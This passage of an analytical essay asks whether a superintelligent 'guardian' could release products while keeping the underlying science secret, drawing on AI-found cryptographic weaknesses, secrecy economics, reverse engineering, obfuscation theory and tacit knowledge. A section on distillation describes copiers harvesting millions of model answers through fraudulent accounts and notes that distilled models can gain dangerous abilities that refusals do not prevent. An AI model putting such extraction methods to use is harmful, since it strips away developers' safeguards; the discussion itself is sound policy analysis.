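More recently, AI companies have held the secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the US government began private talks in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China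 would steal it.

VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, all three companies complied. Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google's research in the area nearly stopped in November.

By late November rumours were spreading on social media. *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how prominent academics set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess recent code-breaking research and advise on how to disclose it. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Outside experts judged that the attack did not threaten systems in use. It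 was unrelated to the secret findings, but the timing confused many people.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies warned in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", but that same day the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call. The NSA gave one reason for hurrying in its release: adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later (quoted at length in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

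On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the discovery and said it was "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the algorithms. The centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The public therefore had the word of two closely allied agencies, but still no evidence that anyone could check.

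On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they said they were withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They were also increasing safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

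The released product was advice, and it gave away some of the secret. Within hours of the NSA's warning, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) compared the algorithms the agency wanted operators to find with those it would still tolerate. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, the common smaller size, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred the same larger curves and keys. Hurst added that readers could not tell from the public wording which of them was right, and did not need to know to act.

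Others offered hints. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem covered both RSA and elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one standard 256-bit curve was broken, but he warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do.

Investors did not wait for the details. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove who owns each coin, fell about 13 per cent on Thursday (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning*, 2026). By early Saturday it was below $41,000, about half its price a month before (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022*, 2026). Shares in cybersecurity companies rose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes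 a US official assuring the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

### The dispute over secrecy

The case for withholding the methods is that people can defend themselves without them, while attackers would find them very useful. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, so publishing an attack now would expose everyone who had not yet replaced theirs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who should see what and when.

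Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports part of this. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to prepare a defence. But it opposes slowing the research itself, because codes earn trust by surviving attacks and mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her view with approval in their joint statement, which seems inconsistent with reports that both had paused such research at the NSA's request.

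Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the experts who know the details have had to promise silence, so everyone else is relying on partial information that may be wrong. When he wrote, NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, had issued one short statement that named no algorithms. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush the change and bring down important systems. An operator who does not know which algorithm is weak also cannot tell which systems to fix first.

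Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. If so, the country could have made the change earlier and more calmly. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which suggests that British officials had not known of it, but this doesn't show what the NSA knew. The question is reasonable because, in the case of DES, the NSA kept a powerful attack secret for many years.

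Much of the disagreement is about how soon someone else will make the same discovery. Two companies have already made it separately, within a few months of each other. A source in the Reuters story carried by Geo News said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are about right, secrecy will probably protect the findings for months, which is a useful head start for the largest companies but much too short for the whole internet. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030.

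The NSA may want to go further. According to the same story, it is considering security clearances for AI industry workers who do sensitive cryptography, and a first look for itself at any significant finding. One source said some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and be forbidden to see it. Soghoian expects the effort to fail because companies abroad would carry on, and told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." That particular objection would not apply to a guardian with worldwide power.

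### Telling an honest secret from a dishonest one

| Case | What the public received | How long the secret lasted | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge isotopes | Radioactive materials | About nine years from the first shipment, for much of the reactor technology | The materials themselves |
| DES | A complete cipher | About 16 years, from 1974 to 1990 | The key length at once, the S-boxes only after 1990 |
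| Dual_EC_DRBG | A random-number generator | The possible back door was public in about a year; its key never has been | That a back door was possible, but not that anyone held the key |
| GCHQ's public-key work | Nothing | About four years before academics had the main methods, 24 before GCHQ admitted to them | Nothing |
| December 2026 | Advice to change standards | Still secret on 7 December 2026 | The recommended standards, but not the weaknesses |

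Hospital patients benefited from the Oak Ridge programme, and the Atomic Energy Commission gained a better reputation. DES gave banks and their customers a cipher that was stronger than they knew, while the NSA kept an attack it could use on other people's ciphers. Whoever held the key to Dual_EC_DRBG would have gained at the expense of everyone who used it. In 2026 the public stands to benefit if most systems change over before an attacker catches up. Until those systems change over, the NSA has information about weaknesses in codes that many people still use.

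When DES and Dual_EC_DRBG were new, an outsider could not have told from official statements which had been designed honestly. Both contained unexplained numbers, and both had the NSA's involvement and a standards body's approval. If anything, DES looked more suspicious, because its critics had already found odd patterns in it.

The advice of December 2026 is easier to trust than either, mainly because it sends users to standards whose designs are public and which cryptographers in many countries have tried for years to break. A user who suspects a trick can also use an old method and a new one together to agree on a key, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both. The companies are also paying to move their own systems early, which suggests they believe the warning.

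A guardian could copy some of this by directing people to publicly understood products wherever one would do, but not for an antiviral that depended on restricted biology. Outside researchers eventually settled the earlier cases. Biham and Shamir cleared the S-boxes of suspicion, and Shumow and Ferguson showed what was wrong with Dual_EC_DRBG. They could do this because they were free to do research in the same field as the NSA. In a restricted field, the guardian's ban would prevent outsiders from doing such work.

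## How much of a field's benefit can products carry without the knowledge?

Without the freedom to work in a field, people can't build on its inventions or check them. Some of an invention's benefits come with the product, but others require knowing how it works. A patient who takes the guardian's antiviral recovers whether or not any doctor understands it. A chemist who understood the drug might adapt it for cattle or use the same principle against a parasite. Economists call such work follow-on innovation. Releasing only the products puts it at risk, separately from any value people place on understanding for its own sake.

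The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, separates instructions for making something work from explanations of why it works, and he gives the explanations a large part in making economic growth continuous about two centuries ago. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), inventors before the Industrial Revolution mostly had only instructions, so they found it hard to improve what they had and wasted effort on perpetual-motion machines. Engineers later used new insights into atmospheric pressure and vacuums to improve the steam engine. If the AI released only products, people would have even less to work with than the craftsmen of 1700, who at least had the instructions.

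The transistor, which Bell Labs invented in 1947, shows the difference between having an object and knowing how to make it. A manufacturer of hearing aids could buy transistors, learn what they did in a circuit and sell a smaller hearing aid. The integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip, came in 1958 and 1959 from Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild, two companies that made their own transistors.

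### How much follow-on work restrictions prevent

Economists have tried to measure this loss by finding cases where a law or contract restricted some inventions but not similar ones. They then count how often later patents or papers cite each group.

American patent law during the Second World War is the nearest parallel to a guardian's secrecy. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep an invention secret, with up to two years in prison for disobeying. It issued more than 11,000 of these orders, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, and cancelled nearly all of those still in force on 30 November 1945. The secret inventions were more important than average, so a simple comparison with other patents would mislead. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) instead used the fact that an application from 1940 could stay secret for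 years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. It compared each year's secret patents with open ones of the same type and age.

Among firms outside the government's war research programme, the secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percentage points more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. Most of the difference came from inventions that other people would have filed three or four years afterwards, and the difference then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of inventions, since people did eventually take up the ideas. He found no detectable effect for the government's research contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers.

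The orders also kept some products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents, and found almost none of those from secret patents in the 1944 and 1946 editions. Some follow-on work may therefore have been lost because researchers lacked products that a guardian would supply.

Much milder restrictions can also discourage people. In 2001 the company Celera published a draft of the human genome that included 1,682 genes the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them freely for non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence for any product. These terms lapsed for each gene once the public project had sequenced it, by 2003 at the latest.

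Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. Part of the gap arose because the public project sequenced genes of known medical interest first. After adjusting for this, Williams estimates that research and products fell by 20 to 30 per cent. Genes that became free in 2003 also stayed behind those that became free in 2002, and the results are consistent with a permanent loss of about one year's research.

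Ordinary patents on genes seem to have done less harm. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later work. One possible reason is that patent applicants have to publish the invention, whereas Celera's contracts stopped people from passing the data on. The harm a restriction does may therefore depend a good deal on exactly what it forbids.

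When a restriction on Bell Labs' patents ended, follow-on inventions rose more among start-ups and individual inventors than among large, old companies. In 1956 the Bell telephone companies settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all 7,820 of their existing patents without charge, having previously asked for between 1 and 6 per cent of the sales price. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) compared about 4,500 of the patents with others of the same age and technical class with the same number of citations before the case began. Over the first five years, follow-on inventions by other companies rose by 17 per cent. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6 per cent among large, old companies.

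All of the increase came from outside the telephone equipment industry. Bell's operating companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factory, so rivals who could now use the patents had hardly any customers. More than half of the patents were useful mainly in industries where Bell did no business, and newcomers there found uses that Bell had not pursued.

Access also seems to make research more varied. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements that eased restrictions on academics who used certain genetically engineered mice to which DuPont held rights. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research that built on papers about these mice with research that built on papers about other engineered mice. After the agreements, new researchers entered the field and explored a wider range of questions, and scientists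 did not create fewer new mice. An earlier version of the study, which Williams cites, estimated that citations rose by 20 to 40 per cent.

The mouse study is partly encouraging for product-only release. Scientists could already read the papers, but they gained easier use of a research tool. A guardian that released good tools might therefore lead to a great deal of new research without explaining how it made them.

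None of these percentages measures the share of a field's value that secrecy destroys, because a citation counts the same whether the later invention is trivial or important. In the Bell, Celera and mouse cases, outsiders could still read about the restricted inventions. A guardian would prevent that, so people's follow-on work inside a restricted field would presumably fall by much more than 20 or 30 per cent, perhaps to nothing.

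### If the guardian does the follow-on work itself

Other people did the follow-on work in all these cases because the owners of the knowledge could not or would not do it all. Bell Labs had about 6,000 employees in 1950, and the 1956 settlement barred Bell from every business except telecommunications. Bell controlled 9,255 patents but used fewer than half of the inventions, according to a 1934 federal investigation cited by Watzinger and colleagues. Celera could have licensed its genes to anyone with a promising idea for a test, but Williams suggests that such negotiations can fail when the owner does not know what the other company's research will cost.

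A guardian that was much better at research than all of humanity would have few of these difficulties. It would not run out of staff, and if it was aligned it would have no commercial reason to neglect a useful idea. It would be in the position of the wartime firms that owned the secret patents. Gross found that secrecy reduced citations by other companies but not a firm's citations of its own inventions, so people who already had the knowledge apparently went on using it.

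The argument is also a reply to Mokyr's point about recipes. Inventors before the Industrial Revolution got stuck because nobody knew why their recipes worked, but the guardian would know. In the 1950s, engineers complained about having to wire together thousands of separate components, and solving the problem took people who understood transistor manufacturing. A guardian that had kept transistor physics to itself could have learned of the complaint and supplied integrated circuits.

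How much benefit is lost by releasing only products therefore depends on the alternative. Any useful product is a gain compared with a complete ban on the field. The guardian might well provide more benefits than open research by people alone, and sooner. The only alternative that would clearly do better is the same guardian publishing everything, and the difference would be whatever people could have added to its work. If people were far behind the guardian in theory, they would add little to that part of the work.

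I find this argument strong for improvements that somebody has already asked for.

This approach is weaker where progress depends on many people trying different things, as in the mouse study. The guardian could run thousands of research teams, but if they were all copies of one mind, they might share its blind spots, and they would all follow the same priorities, whoever set them.

### What only the users know

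Even a perfect researcher needs to know what people want. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather everything people know about their own circumstances. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek wrote that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", a line the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes in the Khaleej Times article *Would AI-enabled communism work*.

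Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge available, although someone would still have to choose them. His argument is therefore a weak objection to a guardian that monopolises virology. It is a stronger objection to a guardian that also decides what everyone should do with the results, but releasing only the products doesn't require that.

Users also invent things. In a 1976 study, the MIT innovation researcher Eric von Hippel examined 111 innovations in scientific instruments such as electron microscopes. Users had invented, built and first tried about 80 per cent of the significant improvements before a manufacturer took them up. Von Hippel later called information about needs "sticky", meaning that it is hard to transfer from the person who has it to someone who could act on it. But the users in this study were mostly scientists who understood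 their instruments, so they may have been much more inventive than people who own a device they don't understand.

Doctors are a better comparison, because they often prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work. In 2006 von Hippel and two colleagues traced 143 new uses for drugs that had reached the American market in 1998, and found that practising clinicians had discovered more than half of them. The antiviral amantadine is an older example. It went on sale in the United States in 1966 to prevent influenza. Two years later a woman with Parkinson's disease told her neurologist, Robert Schwab, that her stiffness and tremor had eased while she was taking it. Schwab tried it on other patients, and it became a treatment for Parkinson's before anyone could properly explain why it helped.

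A guardian might have predicted this effect from theory, or noticed it in medical records before Schwab did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI could weaken Hayek's objection to central control by recording local knowledge that people had never written down, and by processing far more of it. They also warn that centralisation could give people less reason to invest in their own skills. If that happened, users would gradually have less to contribute.

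Users learn some things about a product only by using it. A surgeon may need a month with a new instrument to find out what is wrong with it. People also seldom ask for things they don't know are possible. The guardian could reduce these problems by telling users what it could make, testing prototypes with them and responding quickly to complaints. It would still miss some ideas that occur only to a person who understands both the need and the technology.

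Von Hippel has described a way for users to design things without learning the maker's methods. In the 1980s, chip companies such as LSI Logic gave customers design software with the limits of the manufacturing process built in. An engineer could design a custom chip and test it in simulation while knowing little about how the factory would make it. A guardian could offer similar tools wherever it was safe to let people choose the design.

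### The drug, the material and the fabricator

The tablet would provide most of the antiviral's value. Doctors would need to know the dose, the side effects and which other drugs to avoid, but not the theory of viral infection. The guardian could develop versions for children or for new viruses, and doctors could still discover new uses by accident, as Schwab did. The guardian would have to deliver each of virology's other benefits, such as gene therapies, as a separate product.

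The strong material would also carry most of its value if the guardian released full measurements with it. Engineers would need to know how it behaves under repeated loads and in fires, and how to cut and join it, but not how its atoms produce these properties. Builders used steel for decades before physicists explained in 1934 how defects in crystals let metals bend so easily. Thousands of engineers could apply their own knowledge of bridges or aircraft to the new material. But they could not modify the material itself, so anyone who wanted a transparent version would have to ask the guardian for one.

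The fabricator is the hardest to judge because its value depends on what the guardian lets people make. With open-ended design tools, it could provide more of its field's benefit than either of the others, since its owners could meet needs the guardian didn't know about. If it made only objects from an approved catalogue, its owners would lose most of that advantage and would again have to ask the guardian for anything else.

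## Could people work out the hidden science from the products?

Instead of asking the guardian for something, people could reverse engineer the products it had already released, which means studying them to learn how they work or how to make them. Companies routinely do this with competitors' goods, and a guardian would have to expect skilled people to do it with everything it released. Its antiviral would be in every pharmacy, so samples would be easy to get.

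Any product shows people that it can be made. They may also learn what it consists of, how it behaves and how it was made, depending mostly on the form in which they receive it.

| Form of release | What it consists of | How it behaves | How its maker produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule, such as the antiviral | Nearly everything, down to the atom | Whatever a laboratory can test, including what it binds to in a cell | A few hints from impurities, though chemists can often find their own route |
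| Material, such as the one stronger than steel | Its elements and their arrangement | Whatever a laboratory can test | Often very little |
| Open device, such as the fabricator | Every part, and any software the owner can read | Everything, inside and out | Something, from tool marks and the precision of the parts |
| Sealed device | Size, weight and whatever gets past the seal | What goes in and comes out, and side effects such as heat | Very little |
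| Remote service | Nothing | Its answers, possibly millions of them | Nothing |

### Knowing that something is possible

Research is slow partly because nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough persuades others that they can do it too, so they put more effort into copying it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, several other companies followed with their own within months, some using several times less computing power for training.

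These copiers were experts who already knew most of the theory and were free to use it. A guardian's ban would end that freedom at once, and the expertise would fade as people who had studied the field retired. But any biologist who saw a drug work against many viruses could still infer that those viruses share a weakness. The guardian could disguise this a little by releasing several narrower drugs instead of one broad one, but it could not hide the existence of a cure while using it to treat people.

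### What a molecule gives away

Chemists can usually determine a drug's structure from a small sample. Researchers have done this with the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines, which each contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a chain of about 4,000 chemical letters that instructs the body's cells to make a viral protein. Moderna had not published its vaccine's sequence, but in March 2021 researchers at Stanford University published the sequences of both vaccines after reading them from drops left in used vials.

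Making a vaccine takes more than knowing its sequence, however. In 2021 the World Health Organization chose Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine that factories in poorer countries could make. Moderna would not help, but it had promised not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, so Afrigen based its vaccine on Moderna's sequence. With help from university scientists and a large published literature, Afrigen had laboratory batches by early 2022. It then had to learn to make the vaccine reliably in quantity, and the human trials it had hoped to begin late that year did not start on time. Reading the sequence took less time than these later steps, which would have taken even longer in a field with no published literature.

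A drug can also lead researchers to a whole area of biology that its makers did not know about. Rapamycin, which comes from a soil bacterium, was first described in 1975 as an antifungal compound. In 1991 biologists studying how it stops yeast from growing found the genes it acts through, which they named TOR, for "target of rapamycin". Others soon found the human counterpart, a protein that helps to control cell growth throughout the body.

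An antiviral is probably the worst case for the guardian, because analysts can use the drug itself to find out what it acts on. They could learn which step in an infection it blocks, though not everything the guardian had to know to design it. If several molecules would cure the same disease, the guardian could release the one from which analysts would learn the least.

### Materials and machines

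Working out how a material was made can take much longer. Smiths once made swords from Damascus steel, known for its wavy surface pattern, but they had lost the technique by the nineteenth century. Michael Faraday experimented with this kind of steel around 1820, and museums had plenty of blades to examine, but the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray did not reproduce the pattern convincingly until the 1990s. They found that it depended on traces of elements such as vanadium in the ore. Similarly, an analyst could map the atoms in a piece of the guardian's material without learning how the guardian made it.

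The best-known copy of a complicated machine is the Soviet Tu-4 bomber. The United States had twice refused to supply the Soviet Union with B-29s, but in 1944 several made emergency landings on Soviet territory after raids on Japan. Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber instead of finishing a comparable design of his own. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, flew a second for tests and training, and kept a third for reference. About 900 factories and institutes worked on the project and produced 105,000 drawings.

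The Soviet engineers could not copy everything. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses, so the engineers had to recalculate the structure, and industry had to learn to make unfamiliar alloys. The engines and guns were Soviet designs. Even so, the prototype flew on 19 May 1947, less than three years after the first landing, and weighed less than 1 per cent more than the original. At an air show that August, Western observers thought the first three bombers were the captured B-29s until a fourth appeared.

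Tupolev's team already understood aircraft and needed only to learn the details of a better one from the B-29. A guardian's fabricator might be so far ahead of human engineering that people would learn much less from having one. The best engineers of 1900 could have drawn every part they could see in a modern phone, but the transistors would have been far too small for their microscopes.

That kind of protection weakens as outsiders improve their instruments and theories. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a 1950s book chapter, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that stored secrets cannot protect a country for long while knowledge keeps advancing: "There is no Maginot Line of the brain." A guardian could slow the advance by restricting instruments too, but better microscopes are useful in almost every science, so the restrictions would also hold back fields that aren't dangerous.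 The guardian's own products could also help outsiders, since the owner of a fabricator might use it to build instruments for examining the fabricator itself.

Commercial experience suggests that secrets usually leak quickly. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals generally had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year, though manufacturing processes tended to leak more slowly than products. In an earlier study of 48 new products by Mansfield and two colleagues, copying a product took about 70 per cent as long as developing it and cost about 65 per cent as much, so having the information did not make copying easy.

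Mansfield's figure of a year would be too pessimistic for a guardian. Companies also learned about each other's technology from engineers who changed jobs, from suppliers and customers, and from patent applications, and a guardian would have few such channels. But a guardian would also have billions of users who could examine its products, far more than those companies faced.

Software is often easier to study than hardware, because an analyst can copy it easily and run it as many times as necessary. An update can even reveal the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see what changed. People who are slow to install the update are then at greater risk than before. A guardian would face this problem every time it quietly fixed a weakness that only it knew about.

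AI also makes reverse engineering faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, apparently Russian, that used AI throughout its operations. In several days the group worked out the design of a drone's vision system and identified its parts, its suppliers and an unannounced product. The group had a head start over an ordinary owner because it had stolen the manufacturer's software kit. Still, several days is far less than the years Tupolev's factories needed, and a guardian that let people keep capable AI systems would have to plan for analysts who use them.

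### Sealed devices

A seal hides most of what an owner could learn by looking inside. The guardian's implant would destroy its contents if anyone opened it. Human engineers have built many devices meant to keep secrets from their owners, such as bank cards and games consoles, with mixed results. In 1999 the cryptographer Paul Kocher and two colleagues published a way to recover a smart card's secret key by measuring changes in its electricity use. The card's designers had protected its contents but had not hidden its electricity use. In 2002 Andrew Huang, then a graduate student at MIT, read a secret key from Microsoft's Xbox console by tapping the connection between two of its chips with a home-made circuit board.

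A superintelligent designer would presumably leave fewer gaps. Unlike Microsoft, it could also track its devices, notice when several disappeared and recall the rest. The attacker's main advantage is being able to try many times. Someone with a thousand implants can ruin 999 of them learning how to open the last, so the guardian would have to track broken and discarded devices as carefully as working ones.

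### Learning from a service's answers

The guardian could give people still less to examine by keeping the machine on its own premises and sending out only the results. But AI companies have found that results can be enough to copy an ability. In a technique called distillation, developers train a weaker AI model on a stronger one's outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the word to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which a smaller model learned to match the probabilities a larger one gave to each possible answer. If the larger model rates a picture as 90 per cent likely to show a dog and 9 per cent likely to show a wolf, the smaller one learns more than it would from the label "dog" alone. Developers now usually train their own model to predict the stronger model's written answers instead.

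Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its model Claude without permission. They allegedly made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

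The reported numbers then grew. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories and put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million. That month the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

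China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, and four of the companies did not immediately respond (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere used, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

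Specialists disagree about how much the copiers gained. Epoch AI reviewed what happened when DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones, a method called distillation. The largest of these scored 94 per cent on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97, and 62 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, where R1 scored 72. The smallest scored 34 per cent on the science questions. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can make training several times more efficient, but probably cannot make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power.

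In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks copied answers are useful mainly for starting a model off in a new domain. The developer still has a lot of work to do after that, much of it training by trial and error, and Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that the effect of distillation has been oversold, and that Chinese laboratories probably would not slow down much without it. Anthropic and the US government both have reasons to emphasise the threat, so the sceptics may well be right about its size. But the sceptics do not deny that a model's answers help people build a similar one.

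Someone who distils a service acquires a skill without an explanation of it. Suppose the guardian ran a service that designed a new antiviral whenever a doctor described a new virus. Someone who collected enough descriptions and designs could train a private system to do the same, and that system would not refuse any requests. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. If that holds for more advanced systems, a general-purpose service could not be made safe just by refusing dangerous questions.

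A guardian could use most of the companies' defences too. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it answers, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the responses sent to suspected copiers, but a guardian that gave some doctors slightly worse drug designs could harm their patients. Restricting access seems to work better. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. A guardian could also look for the large computers a copier would need for training, and limit how many answers any one person received.

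### Can a program hide how it works?

If people ran the guardian's software on their own machines, the guardian would have reason to scramble the code so that nobody could understand it, which programmers call obfuscation. A perfectly obfuscated program would reveal only what a user could learn by giving it inputs and reading the outputs, as with a remote service.

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. The core of the proof needs two small programs and two long secret numbers, a and b:

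- Program C outputs b if its input is a, and 0 for any other input.
- Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 if it is not.

Someone who can only send inputs to C has practically no chance of guessing a, so to them C looks like a program that always outputs 0. With the code of C, they could tell the two apart by feeding it to D, which outputs 1 for C and 0 for a program that always outputs 0. Scrambling the code does not prevent this, because D checks only whether the program turns a into b, and the scrambled version must still do that. The code therefore always reveals something that the outputs alone do not.

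C and D are artificial programs built to defeat obfuscation, so the theorem leaves open whether some method could protect the particular program a guardian wanted to protect. Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell in any reasonable time which of them an obfuscated program came from. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that this is in one sense the best possible obfuscation, because the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar size that does the same job. It might still reveal a great deal if no program can do the job without revealing it.

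For years cryptographers could not build even this on assumptions they trusted. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai managed it in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2021). Their construction is secure if four kinds of mathematical problem are as hard as cryptographers believe. One kind concerns elliptic curves with an extra operation called a pairing. Two involve recovering hidden numbers from equations that contain errors, which are small in one kind and occasional in the other. The last involves very simple generators of random-looking numbers.

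The events of late 2026 cast some doubt on the elliptic curves. If Valsorda was right that Anthropic and OpenAI have found a weakness in ordinary 256-bit curves, curves with pairings may well be affected too. A large quantum computer would break those curves in any case. The attack that Anthropic published on 30 November is less worrying here because it applies to lattice problems with extra algebraic structure, which the 2021 construction does not use. Jain, Lin and Sahai also later found a version that needs no lattice assumption. Neither result is known to break the construction, but outsiders can't test it against findings that the companies are withholding.

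Known versions are also far too slow to be practical. A guardian might find a faster one with a firmer basis, and only the guardian would need to be convinced it was secure. Even that version would protect only programs, since no comparable theory exists for tablets or steel. It also would not stop anyone from distilling the program's answers.

### The skill that is not in the product

Copiers also have to acquire tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and never fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s and found that none had succeeded from published articles alone. Each needed contact with people who had already built one.

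Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who described a craft that newcomers spent years learning from experienced colleagues. The paper also looks at countries that had help with their first bomb. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test their own bomb until August 1949, four years after the American test. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain, which decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, did not test one until October 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the skill could die out if designers stopped working and passed on nothing, and that a later generation would then have to reinvent it.

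Both countries first had to build plants to produce plutonium, so part of those delays had nothing to do with skill. There is also evidence that outsiders can make substantial progress without teachers. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years, but did not have to build it.

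Even a product's original makers can lose the ability to make it. When the United States resumed production of Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads, the new batches did not work properly. Investigators found that the material needed an impurity that the old process had left in and modern purification removed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered.

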